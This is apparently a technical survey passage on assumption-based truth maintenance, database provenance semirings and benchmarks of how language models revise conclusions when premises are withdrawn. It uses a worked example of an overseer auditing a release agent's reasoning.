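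With environments limited to eight assumptions, the 16-pair example took 15 seconds. The last claim's label was empty because each of its 65,536 environments needs 16 assumptions. An overseer who thought the label was complete would wrongly withdraw that claim. Ngair and Provan got a more useful result by giving one assumption in each pair a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 100. The program then found a lowest-cost environment for every claim in less than 0.2 seconds.

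Forbus and de Kleer (1988), in *Focusing the ATMS*, restrict the reasoning that produces the labels. The problem solver chooses a focus, the set of assumptions behind its current task, and runs the rules for that task only when their premises follow from the focus. For example, if an engineer designing a chip switches to a different semiconductor material, the design program should stop working on the old design, even though it may still be consistent.

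The labels are still complete for the recorded justifications, but some justifications may be missing. In the release example, a solver that focused on {a, b} would derive e and f but never record that the audit report also supports f. Ngair and Provan object that focusing makes the problem solver take decisions that an ATMS should spare it. Forbus and de Kleer think the problem solver should make those decisions, because the maintenance system has no information about the task.

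*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) describes a third method, which compresses labels by treating a derived claim as an assumption. If the label of e grew too long, the system would replace it with {e}, and the label of f would become {a, e}, {c}. To check whether f holds given a and b, the system first works out that e follows from them, then tests the larger set {a, b, e}.

DeCoste and Collins tested their system on models of physical devices. For a mechanical linkage, the average label shrank from 9.91 environments to 1.46, and total running time fell from 480 to 244 seconds. For a smaller model of liquid flowing between two containers, the time fell only from 36.4 to 33.5 seconds. The system does more work per query, and some tasks, including one method of circuit diagnosis, need the full labels. Compression can also mislead an auditor who reads the labels directly. The compressed label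 of f doesn't include b, so a search for claims that depend on the build log would miss f.

### What an overseer can look up

With complete labels, an overseer can answer several questions by comparing sets:

| Question | What to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does f survive the loss of c? | Whether any environment of f leaves out c | Yes, {a, b} |
| Does f hold given only a and d? | Whether {a, d} contains an environment of f | No |
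| Does f need any particular assumption? | Whether all environments of f share a member | No |
| Does f hold whenever e does? | Whether each environment of e contains one of f | Yes |

A program can answer the first two questions without labels by taking the remaining assumptions as given and following the justifications forward to see whether it reaches f. This is fast even on a large record. Labels are worth computing when an overseer has many such questions or wants to see all the smallest supporting sets of assumptions. Provan points out that reading a stored label takes constant time, but updating the labels can, in the worst case, take as long as recalculating them all.

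The label leaves out d and e, so the overseer has to go back to the justifications to find out how the agent reached f.

Labels show what happens when an assumption fails, but not when a justification turns out to be wrong. *An Assumption Based TMS* recommends adding an extra assumption to any justification that someone may want to retract. Let s be "a genuine audit report is sufficient by itself", and let f follow from c and s instead of c alone. The label of f becomes {a, b}, {c, s}, {c, d}. If the overseer rejects s, {a, b} and {c, d} remain, so the label now shows that the repeated tests matter. Deleting the justification outright could take far more work, because the system might have to remove nogoods that depended on it and then restore environments throughout the record.

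Some questions require a search even when the labels are complete. Provan proved that finding the largest consistent sets of assumptions, such as {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}, is NP-hard in general. To overturn f, an overseer has to withdraw at least one assumption from each of f's environments, and finding the smallest set to withdraw is also NP-hard in general.

Ngair and Provan developed a way to do a similar search in circuit diagnosis without first listing every environment. A conflict is a set of components that can't all be working, so a diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. They describe a circuit with 2^n smallest conflicts but only 2n + 1 smallest diagnoses. Their program starts with a partial diagnosis, looks for a conflict that shares no component with it, and adds one component from that conflict. With n = 15 and at most four faulty components, it took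 286 seconds, while a program that didn't use conflicts to choose components took 2,260.

An overseer can use the same method to search for ways to overturn f. After withdrawing c, the overseer asks for one remaining environment of f and gets {a, b}. Withdrawing a or b as well leaves f without support.

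## How provenance semirings calculate the support of a result

A database stores data in tables, and a query computes a new table from them. If a row of the result looks wrong, the user needs to know which stored rows produced it. Database researchers call this information provenance. They proposed several versions of it around 2000, and later found that a single calculation, using little more than school algebra, yields most of them. The calculation also works on a justification graph.

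### Four kinds of provenance

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, compare the main versions on a small travel database. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The result has one row for BayTours, which has an entry in the agency table (t1) and two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz (t5) and one to Monterey (t6). The provenance of that row can take four forms:

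- Lineage is the set of all stored rows that contributed, here {t1, t5, t6}. Cui, Widom and Wiener defined it in 2000.
- Why-provenance lists separate sets of rows, each sufficient to put the row in the result. Here they are {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced it in 2001.
- How-provenance is a formula, here t1·t5 + t1·t6, which also records how often a derivation uses each row. It comes from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*.
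- Where-provenance, also from Buneman, Khanna and Tan, traces a single value to the cell that the query copied it from. The phone number came from the phone column of t1.

Lineage alone doesn't show that BayTours would stay in the result if it cancelled the Monterey tour. Green and colleagues give an example in which two result rows have the same lineage, {r, s}, but the query can produce the first from r alone and the second from s alone. Deleting r removes only the first row.

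Papers use these names differently. Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the flat set that Cheney and colleagues call "lineage", and *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) lists three different structures that researchers have called lineage. An auditor whose software offers "lineage" should therefore check whether it records alternative sources separately.

### Rules for adding and multiplying

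Before 2007, researchers already attached annotations to rows and carried them through queries. An annotation could be a count, a true-or-false condition, a random event or a set of source rows. Green and colleagues noticed that the calculations for all of these had the same form. One operation combined the annotations on rows that the query used together, and another combined the annotations on rows that were alternative ways to get the same result.

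The structure they share is a commutative semiring. It consists of a set K, two operations written + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1. For all x, y and z in K:

- Addition can take its terms in any order or grouping, and x + 0 = x.
- Multiplication can take its factors in any order or grouping, and x·1 = x.
- Multiplication distributes over addition, so x·(y + z) = x·y + x·z.
- Multiplying by 0 gives 0.

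The whole numbers from 0 upwards form a commutative semiring. So do the values true and false, with OR as addition and AND as multiplication. A semiring needs no subtraction or division.

An annotated relation is a table that gives every possible row an element of K. Rows marked 0 are absent, and only finitely many rows may have any other mark. A query then calculates the marks in its result as follows:

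| Operation | What it does | Mark on a result row |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Combines matching rows from two tables | Product of the two rows' marks |
| Union | Merges two tables | Sum of the row's marks in the two tables |
| Projection | Drops some columns, which can make several rows identical | Sum of the marks on the rows that became identical |
| Selection | Keeps only rows that meet a condition | Old mark times 1 if the row meets the condition, times 0 if not |

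Database software reorders joins, applies selections earlier and distributes joins over unions to make queries faster. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of such rewritings leaves the marks unchanged if and only if K is a commutative semiring, so a designer who wants to use all of them must combine marks in ways that obey the semiring laws.

### The polynomial of the release example

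In the release example, each assumption can serve as a stored row marked with its own letter. A justification acts like a join, because it needs all its premises together, and alternative justifications act like a union. The claim e, "the binary matches the source", gets the mark a·b. The three justifications for f, "this release is safe to publish", contribute e·a, c and c·d, so f gets

e·a + c + c·d = a²b + c + cd.

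This is the provenance polynomial of f. Each term is a derivation from assumptions. The exponent in a²b shows that the build route uses the signing key twice, once to authenticate the log and once to authenticate the binary. If the agent had two rules that each cleared a release from the audit report alone, the second term would be 2c.

Adding further laws to the algebra turns the polynomial into simpler forms, each with less information:

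| Form | Extra step | Result for f |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance polynomial | None | a²b + c + cd |
| Absorptive polynomial | x + xy = x | a²b + c |
| Why-provenance | x + x = x and x·x = x | {a, b}, {c}, {c, d} |
| Minimal why-provenance | x·x = x and x + xy = x | {a, b}, {c} |
| Lineage | Merge the why-provenance into one set | {a, b, c, d} |

The absorption law, x + xy = x, removes any derivation that uses all the inputs of another derivation plus others. Here it removes cd because c alone is enough to derive the result. Cheney and colleagues show that lineage can be computed from why-provenance but not from the minimal form, which no longer contains d.

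As a formula, the minimal form is ab + c, which corresponds to the label that an assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS) gives f. *The Common Order-Theoretic Structure of Version Spaces and ATMS's* (Gunter, Ngair and colleagues, 1990) describes the label calculation in terms of the set of all environments in which each claim holds. To apply a justification, the system intersects the premises' sets and merges the result into the conclusion's set. Intersection corresponds to multiplication, union to addition, and keeping only the minimal environments, as the label does, to absorption.

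The match holds only before the ATMS removes nogoods, a step that Gunter and colleagues leave until last. After the fingerprint mismatch between the build log and the audit report, "this release can skip manual review" has an empty label, but its polynomial is still abc. An auditor using the polynomial has to check separately whether b and c can both be true.

### Putting values into the polynomial

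To answer a question about f, the overseer chooses a semiring, gives each assumption a value in it and evaluates a²b + c + cd. Tannen's talk and a lecture by Suciu (2026), in *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations*, use the semirings below.

| Question | + means | · means | Values of a, b, c, d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations does f have? | Add | Multiply | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
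| Does f survive the loss of c? | OR | AND | True, true, false, true | True |
| What does the cheapest derivation cost? | Take the lower | Add | 1, 2, 5, 1 | 4 |
| What clearance does a reader need? | Take the lower | Take the higher | Public, secret, confidential, top secret | Confidential |

In the cost row, the three derivations cost 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, 5 and 5 + 1 = 6. The minimum, 4, assumes that the agent repeats the key check each time it uses the key. If it checks once and reuses the result, the build route costs 3, which is what ab + c gives. Absorption doesn't change the answer, because an extra premise can never lower a derivation's cost, but dropping the exponent reduces it to 3.

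In the clearance row, a reader with confidential clearance may learn that the release is safe and see the audit route, but not the build log. Some agent systems attach source labels to data, and these labels combine in a similar way.

Probability needs more care, because the chance that at least one of two derivations holds depends on how much they overlap. Suppose the key is valid with probability 0.9, the log is authentic with probability 0.8 and the report is genuine with probability 0.7, all independently. Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, defines the probability of a result as the total probability of all the cases in which its true-or-false formula holds. For ab + c, there are two kinds of case:

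- The report is genuine, with probability 0.7.
- The report is not genuine but the key and log are both good, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.

The total is 0.916. The value of d makes no difference, because the repeated tests count only if the report is genuine.

Substituting the probabilities directly into the polynomial gives a result that is too low. The term a²b becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, as if the key could be valid for the log but invalid for the binary. Combining 0.648 with the report gives 1 − 0.352 × 0.3 = 0.894. Treating c and cd as independent makes the result too high, because it counts the same report as two independent reports. With d at 0.5 and the build route correctly at 0.72, the result is 0.945.

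Green and colleagues avoid both errors by marking each row with an event, the set of possible situations in which the row exists. Union and intersection of events obey the semiring laws, and the software calculates a probability only from the final event. The figure of 0.916 still depends on assuming independence. If an attacker who forged the log would usually forge the report too, the true probability would be lower. It could be as low as 0.72 if the report were genuine only when the build evidence was good.

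### Calculating once and evaluating many times

In the table of questions, each answer came from the same polynomial. Green and colleagues proved that this always works for queries built from the operations above. Once someone has given every letter a value in a commutative semiring K, there is exactly one way to extend those values to all polynomials while respecting addition, multiplication, 0 and 1. Running the query on letters and then substituting the values gives the same marks as running it on the values directly:

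q(R) = Eval(q(R̄)).

Here q is the query, R is the table marked with values from K, R̄ is the same table marked with letters, and Eval is the substitution of values for letters. In one of the paper's examples, a result row has the polynomial 2r² + rs. If the stored table contains five copies of row r and one of row s, the polynomial evaluates to 2 × 25 + 5 = 55, the number of copies of the result row the query returns.

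Because of this property, polynomials are called universal for commutative semirings. An overseer can store the polynomial and later evaluate it with trust levels defined after the agent ran.

The theorem does not cover where-provenance, which records where each value in a result was copied from. Cheney and colleagues prove this with a row that has the value 1 in both of its columns. A query that swaps the columns changes which column each 1 comes from, but it returns an identical row with an identical mark in every semiring, because the marks are attached to whole rows rather than single values.

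A polynomial can become very long when it is multiplied out. In the example of 20 platforms and two laboratories, the support for "all platforms passed" is (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₂₀ + y₂₀). Multiplying this out produces one term for each of the million environments in the ATMS label. *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic* (Grädel and Tannen, 2024) notes the same difference in length between a short expression and its expanded form.

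Database systems therefore store the unexpanded formula as a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications in which several results can share parts. A single pass through the circuit can count derivations, find the lowest-weight derivation, or test what happens when an assumption fails. Listing all the minimal sets of assumptions still takes a lot of computation, but is only necessary on request.

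*On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) describes ProvSQL, a PostgreSQL extension that implements provenance semirings. It gives each stored row a random identifier, rewrites each query so that the result includes a provenance column, and adds to one shared circuit. The developers first kept the circuit in an ordinary table, but every query then caused a large number of updates. They next tried shared memory, which was too small and lost its contents on restart, and finally moved the circuit to files on disk managed by a single process. For ORCHESTRA, an earlier system for sharing data between organizations, Tannen reports that recording provenance added about 30% overhead.

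### When equivalent queries have different provenance

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same rows for every database. Their polynomials can still differ, because the rewritings that Green and colleagues proved safe do not include removing a repeated join or a repeated union. Cheney and colleagues compare a query that copies a table with one that also joins each row to every row with the same first value. Both queries return the same rows, but the first gives one of those rows the mark t and the second gives it t² + t·t′, where t′ is the mark of another stored row.

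The minimal form of both marks is t. Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved that minimal why-provenance is the same for all equivalent queries, while lineage, full why-provenance, how-provenance and where-provenance can differ between them. Green (2011) showed in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations* that, for several of these kinds of mark, a program can decide whether two join queries are equivalent even when the marks include counts.

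Suppose a second agent derives f directly from the key and the log, without the intermediate claim e. Its polynomial for f is ab + c + cd, and its lowest-weight derivation has weight 3 instead of 4. Both agents' polynomials have the minimal form ab + c, so the same withdrawals overturn f for both. An auditor should compare minimal forms to see whether the agents' conclusions rest on the same support, and use the full polynomials to examine how each agent worked.

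### Recursion

Some rules feed their conclusions back into their own premises, like the two that link "the build machine is free of malware" with "the virus scanner works". Let s be "the scan found nothing", which supports the first claim only together with a working scanner, and let i be the technician's inspection, which supports it alone. If x is the mark on "free of malware", the rules give the equation

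x = i + s·x.

Green and colleagues take the smallest solution, which they reach by starting from 0 and applying the rules repeatedly. Here it is i + is + is² + is³ + …, because each trip around the circle counts as another derivation. Calculating with this infinite sum, called a formal power series, requires a semiring in which infinite sums have a value, so counts need an extra element for infinity. Without the inspection, the equation is x = s·x and the smallest solution is 0, so the claim has no support. A truth maintenance system would also mark it OUT.

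Absorption reduces the infinite sum to i, because every term after the first contains i. Tannen notes that absorptive polynomials always stay finite under recursion and that one can still calculate lowest costs from them.

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) questions whether an infinite number of derivations is a useful answer for Datalog, a language for writing recursive rules of this kind. It examines several other definitions of provenance, including one that ignores any derivation in which a fact helps to derive itself, and one that keeps only the derivations with the fewest levels, as some Datalog software does. Under either definition, the machine example has the single derivation i. An auditor who reads a count of derivations from a recursive system therefore needs to know which definition the system uses.

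### Negation and totals

The rules so far assume that adding a row can never remove a result. Senellart (2017) shows what changes when a query also uses absence. In a small table of intelligence staff, John and Paul work in New York. A query for cities with exactly one employee leaves New York out, but its provenance still exists:

(John and not Paul) or (Paul and not John).

Deleting either record would bring New York into the result. Withdrawing a premise can therefore create a new conclusion when negation is involved, and an overseer who then checks only existing conclusions will miss it.

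True-or-false formulas handle negation easily, but counts and polynomials do not. One approach, which ProvSQL uses, adds a limited subtraction. For counts, this is the larger of x − y and 0. Some familiar laws then fail, so two very similar queries may have different provenance, and ordinary polynomials are no longer universal.

Grädel and Tannen instead give each fact two letters, one for its presence and one for its absence, and set their product to 0. Suppose the agent accepts the signing key because there is no revocation notice. Let j stand for the presence of a notice and n for its absence, so j·n = 0. Replacing a with n in the polynomial gives n²b + c + cd. When someone finds a notice, n becomes 0 and only the audit routes, c + cd, remain. Setting j·n to 0 also removes any derivation that relies on both, much as an ATMS removes an environment that contains a nogood.

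The letter n stands for the fact that no notice exists, which is a stronger claim than the label OUT on j. A designer who marks every failed search with n treats the failure to find a notice as evidence that none exists.

Totals and averages need another extension, because one number can depend on many rows. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen attach provenance to each contribution to the total. In a count of the cities in the staff table, New York contributes 1 as long as John's or Paul's record is present, so deleting both reduces the count from 3 to 2. An agent that reports "three laboratories passed this build" could keep the same kind of record, which would let an overseer correct the number without discarding the claim.

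### Networks that supply the facts

Neurosymbolic programs combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network turns an image or text into facts with probabilities, and the rules derive conclusions from those facts. Scallop, a Datalog-based language for writing such programs, lets the programmer choose the semiring that determines how probabilities are combined when the rules are applied.

In the release example, a network might read a scan of the audit report and output c = 0.7 as the probability that the report is genuine. The rules would then calculate 0.916 for f, as before. They also calculate how strongly f depends on the network's output. The probability of f is ab + c − abc, so a small change in c changes it by 1 − ab = 0.28 times as much. During training, the software uses such rates to pass an error in the final answer back to the network. The network can therefore learn to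 read reports from examples labelled only with whether each release was safe.

Exact probabilities can take too long to calculate, so Scallop can keep just the k most probable derivations of each conclusion. With k = 1, it would keep the build route at 0.72 and drop the audit report at 0.70. That may be good enough for training, but it is a poor record for an audit, because an overseer would wrongly conclude that f loses its support if the key is invalid and that losing the report makes no difference.

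The provenance in such a program starts at the network's output. It shows that f depends on the claim "the report is genuine", but it doesn't show whether the network based that claim on the signature, the letterhead or a smudge in the corner of the scan.

### What a neural step lacks

Software can calculate a polynomial only if each operation uses its inputs in a known way. A join needs both rows and a union needs only one, whatever the rows contain. When a language model writes "this release is safe", there is no guarantee of how it used its inputs. The same model may combine two documents in one case, treat them as alternatives in another and ignore both in a third.

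Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and Suciu shows that multiplying two matrices is a join followed by a projection, with ordinary numbers as marks. But these numbers can be negative, so a mark of 0 doesn't always mean that support is missing. Contributions of 3 and −3, for example, add to 0 even though both inputs took part. Grädel and Tannen prove that a non-zero mark reliably corresponds to a true statement only if non-zero marks can never add or multiply to 0.

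Networks also apply non-linear functions between the multiplications, and these functions have no counterpart among the semiring operations. Attention adds a further difficulty because the network calculates the attention weights from the text itself, so the way it combines its inputs depends on their content.

Boolean provenance can be found without knowing which operations produced a result. Senellart (2017) defines it, for any function from a set of inputs to a result, as the list of input combinations for which the result appears. An experimenter could in principle find it for a language model by running the model on every combination with the random choices held fixed. With 20 documents, that takes more than a million runs. Adding a document can also make a model drop a conclusion, so a formula describing the combinations may need negation.

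For a model's answer, such a formula describes only causal reliance. If an agent approves the release exactly when its context contains the manager's reassuring message, m, then the Boolean provenance of its approval is m. In a database, the formula also gives logical support because the query's operations define what counts as a valid result, but nothing comparable defines a valid answer for a model.

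A cautious designer can treat each call to the model as a join of everything in its context. If the context contains the four assumptions and the manager's message, f has the polynomial abcdm. This rule is sensible for secrecy, since f gets the highest clearance level of anything the model read, but it is far too strict for retraction, because losing any one item, including the manager's message, would remove f.

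## What language models do when a premise is withdrawn

A language model keeps no list of justifications, but it might behave as though it did. To test this, an experimenter can give a model some evidence, ask for a conclusion, withdraw part of the evidence and ask again. In the release example, a model that tracked support would still approve the release if an overseer withdrew only the audit report, but not if the overseer withdrew both the report and the signing key.

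A fair test must include cases where the withdrawn premise was the only support for the answer and cases where other support remains. With only the first kind, a model can get full marks by changing its answer after every withdrawal, and with only the second, by never changing it. To do well on both, it has to work out what the remaining evidence supports.

### Giving up answers that still have support

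*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, November 2026) reports such a test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models come from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families and have roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Each test is a two-stage conversation. The model first reads the evidence and answers a question. A second message then withdraws some of the evidence, without saying it was false, and repeats the question. The original evidence and the model's first answer stay in its context, so the model itself has to disregard the withdrawn part.

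In the simplest task, three candidates have scores and one of them has priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has it. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The answer is B, and it stays B when the second message withdraws B's priority, because B also has the highest score. In the other version, B swaps scores with another candidate, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer.

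The models' first answers were almost always right. After a premise was withdrawn, the models were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same.

The models vary widely around this average. When the answer should stand, OLMo-3 7B got it right in 0.2% of cases, Qwen3-14B in 17.1%, Llama 3.1 8B in 91.1% and Qwen3-32B in 97.8%. Some of the models' explanations show a misreading. In one case, candidate S had the top score of 837, but two Gemma models chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They had dropped S from the comparison along with S's priority. When the answer should change, this mistake doesn't make the answer wrong, because S is no longer the right choice.

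Park and colleagues also let the models write a short reason before answering, and adapted three existing sets of problems. The bAbI questions ask where a person is, given reports of people's movements. The FOLIO and ProofWriter questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given some premises. ProofWriter is the closest to a justification graph, because each withdrawal removes three facts or rules and either leaves at least one complete set of supporting premises intact or breaks every such set.

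| Task | First answer | Should stand: answer only | Should stand: with a reason | Should change: answer only | Should change: with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

In all four tasks, writing a reason raised accuracy on answers that should stand, but it closed the gap only on bAbI. The low scores on the two logic sets partly reflect problems that the models could not solve in the first place, since the second answer counts whether or not the first was right. In FOLIO, when the answer should change, the right new answer is always "unknown", so a model that answers "unknown" after any withdrawal scores well on those cases. Qwen3-32B, which did so well on the priority task, got 82.2%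 of its first answers right on FOLIO but only 40.8% of the second answers that should have stood. The 1,000 FOLIO test examples are variations on just 24 original problems, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Some models also treated unsupported statements as false. In a ProofWriter case where a statement had lost all its support, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" and then answered "false" instead of "unknown".

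### Instructions, attention and training

Specific instructions made little difference. Park and colleagues told five of the models, for example, to keep their previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. Accuracy on cases where the answer should not change rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a general reminder to answer carefully. With the specific instructions, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the priority task but fell by 0.8 on FOLIO, the two extremes. These differences are uncertain because the runs without instructions started from separately generated first answers.

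Park and colleagues tested what the second answer depended on by blocking attention from the last input token to the original evidence, the model's first answer, or both. On the priority task, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy on answers that should stand by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9. This suggests that the models used the scores again, but the other tasks showed no consistent pattern. Blocking both lowered accuracy by nearly 40 points on bAbI but had almost no effect on FOLIO.

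A small effect does not show that a model ignored the evidence. Information can reach the answer through the tokens in between, and the block no longer applied once the model began generating text. The blocked and unblocked runs also differed in their software and first answers, so Park and colleagues warn against interpreting the differences as causal effects.

Further training worked much better. Park and colleagues trained five models on correct second answers, separately for each task. Average accuracy on answers that should stand rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task, and Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the priority task. But models trained only on the priority task gained just 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. On FOLIO they also became 3.6 points worse at changing answers that should change. They seem to have learned mostly how the priority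 task works, rather than how to check what support remains in general.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit with Qwen3.5-4B. After training on formal problems in which arguments support and defeat one another, the model solved 53.3% of new problems, up from 20.4%. But its score on Belief-R, an older test in ordinary language, stayed at about 50%.

### Other tests and newer models

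*Belief Revision* (2024) introduced Belief-R, a test that adds a premise instead of withdrawing one. Its score combines accuracy on conclusions the model should keep with accuracy on conclusions it should drop. The best models of 2024 scored about 50%, and models that did well on one half usually did badly on the other. In 2026, Qwen3.5-4B also scored about 50% while almost never revising a conclusion, so a model can reach that score by keeping its first answer.

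*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) removes premises over several turns of conversation and reports that models often fail to stay consistent. As Park and colleagues point out, though, it removes premises only where the answer should change, so it can't detect a model that gives up conclusions too easily when a premise is withdrawn. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) has the same gap. In its test, Qwen3-1.7B kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where the answer should have changed, but the test had only 30 cases in all.

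*AGM-Bench* covers seven models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Over a series of revisions, the models kept using retracted information and also dropped beliefs that the changes did not affect. The reasoning models handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models did, but got worse faster as the revisions added up.

Which mistake a model makes may depend on how the change reaches it. A model explicitly told to withdraw a premise often drops the conclusion too, but a model given a new fact that defeats the conclusion often keeps it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested the second situation in August 2026, using rules with exceptions about made-up things. When a new fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5.1 held, the model gave the right new answer only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini correctly said that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4% of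 such cases, but got the conclusion itself right in only 20.3%. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, but with it the gap was less than one point.

A change is harder to notice when nobody announces it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens in which a later remark makes an earlier fact out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 55.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%.

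Some STALE questions ask directly whether the old fact still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92% of these right when the new remark was about the same thing, such as a new home address, and 69% when the model had to infer a consequence, as in the example of the leg and the bicycle. When a question took the old fact for granted, the scores fell to 30% and 14%. The old fact is out of date in all 400 scenarios, so a model could do well by treating every old fact as outdated.

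*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of case and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. A user sets out a task over several messages, proposes a change, and then accepts or rejects it. In the 103 mathematics tasks, the change is to a number in the problem, and that number works much like a premise.

GPT-5.6 Luna solved 77% of these problems when the user proposed no change, 62% after a rejected change and 64% after an accepted one. Extra messages that only clarified the problem lowered its score by just 3 points. Claude Sonnet 5 solved only 65% when the user proposed no change, but it did no worse after either decision. Across ten models and all task types, the rejected proposal appeared in 60% of the new errors that followed a rejection.

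Models do better when the problem spells out every rule and conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the 1,440 formal problems that Deveci and colleagues set. Some of these involve predicting which claims change status after an update. The model gave a completely correct account of where a claim's support failed, and what defeated it, in only 57.5% of cases.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and small open models are a poor guide to them. Qwen3-32B was already nearly perfect on the priority task, and the models that Park and colleagues tested wrote only short reasons, whereas newer models may reason at length. The small models do show that a model can answer correctly from the evidence and still fail to recognize what else supports the answer. Researchers can also retrain small open models and block their attention, which outsiders cannot do with a closed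 model.

### Facts stored in the weights

So far the withdrawn premise has always been in the model's context. A model also answers from facts it learned in training. These are stored in its weights, with no list of which facts support which others. Editing methods adjust the weights so that the model answers a particular question differently.

Suppose an editor changes a company's headquarters from Oslo to Lyon. The model should also change its answers about which country's employment law applies and which currency the company pays its rent in, but not about who founded the company. Some answers may stay the same because they have other support. For example, if the company also has a warehouse in Oslo, it still has staff in Norway. A test that covers only the headquarters' location would not show whether the model handles these other answers correctly.

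*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) compared ways of correcting a model's mistaken beliefs and found that well-tuned general-purpose optimizers sometimes beat methods designed for this task. It also introduced graphs of the connections between a model's beliefs. However, answers that change together after an edit show causal reliance but not logical support. The study counted a belief as updated once the model's answer changed, even if the old answer was still almost as probable as the new one.

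Later work has not shown that edits carry over reliably. *BeliefShift* (2026) cites research by Hase and colleagues arguing that current editing methods lack consistency, which requires related beliefs to change where they should, and locality, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same. This is weaker evidence than the tests of premises in context. Editing is also a poor substitute for retraction because it usually replaces the old fact with a new one, and an overseer who has only lost confidence in the Oslo address has no new address to supply.

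### Stored reasons and fresh answers

If a model stops approving the release when the audit report is withdrawn, even though the key and the log remain, it isn't reliably tracking alternative support. The overseer therefore can't rely on its answers to learn which conclusions survive a retraction. The model may still have the ability to track alternative support, since Qwen3-14B became almost perfect on the priority task after training on final answers alone.

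A model could pass both kinds of case without having stored any reasons. Doyle's system keeps a conclusion by finding another valid justification on record. A language model can instead solve the problem again from the remaining evidence and reach the same answer. Its second answer shows that it approves the release without the report, but not what it based its first approval on. It may have first approved the release because of the release manager's reassuring message, and considered the build evidence only after the report was withdrawn.

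Solving the problem again is enough for an overseer who only needs the right decision after each retraction. But an overseer who wants to know in advance which conclusions depend on the audit report would have to ask the model about every conclusion again, with the report withdrawn both alone and in combination with other evidence. Any of the new answers could be wrong.

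## Recovering dependencies from written reasoning

An overseer who wants to know what depends on the audit report could examine the reasoning a model has already written instead of asking it about every conclusion again. An annotator, usually another language model, can read the text and mark which earlier steps each step follows from. These marks form a graph of logical support as the annotator judges it. An experimenter can instead change part of the text and measure how the rest changes, which gives a graph of causal reliance. On the evidence so far, the two graphs have little in common.

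### Extracting a graph from the text

Extraction usually takes three operations:

1. Split the text into steps.
2. For each step, have the annotator list a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows.
3. Draw an arrow from each listed step to the new one.

Liu and colleagues use a typical prompt. Their annotator, DeepSeek V4 Pro, receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps. For each step, it must choose a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to support it and contains no unnecessary steps. It must not add an arrow between two steps just because they concern the same thing, or invent steps that the solution skipped.

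Suppose the release agent writes out its six claims as numbered steps. For e, "the binary matches the source", the annotator would list a (the key is valid) and b (the log is authentic). For f, "this release is safe to publish", the annotator would have to choose between {c} and {e, a}, because the prompt requires a minimal set. But the prompt also requires every step the solution actually used. If the agent wrote "the report is genuine and the binary matches, so the release is safe", it used both routes, and the combined set is not minimal, so the annotator has to break one of the two instructions.

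The graph also leaves out source material that some audits need to trace. The original question and any supplied documents count as available to every step, so a step that only takes a fact from a document has no parents. If the audit report is one of those documents, no arrow runs from it to c, and an overseer who learns that the report was forged has to search the text for steps that used it.

*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the graph as it solves the problem. Each step consists of a short piece of reasoning, the numbers of its parent steps and a single conclusion. One problem is to find how many integers k between −300 and 300 give the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k exactly one real solution. In one step of the answer, the model explains that a logarithm needs a positive argument, names the step containing the equation as the parent, and concludes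 that x > 1. This is declared support because the model that solves the problem also names each step's parents.

Zhang and colleagues call a solution logically closed if every step except the last is a parent of some later step. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer 52.4% of the time, but only 17.0% of its solutions were both right and closed. With extended thinking, the figures rose to 64.0% and 35.9%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models partly search for answers instead of deriving them.

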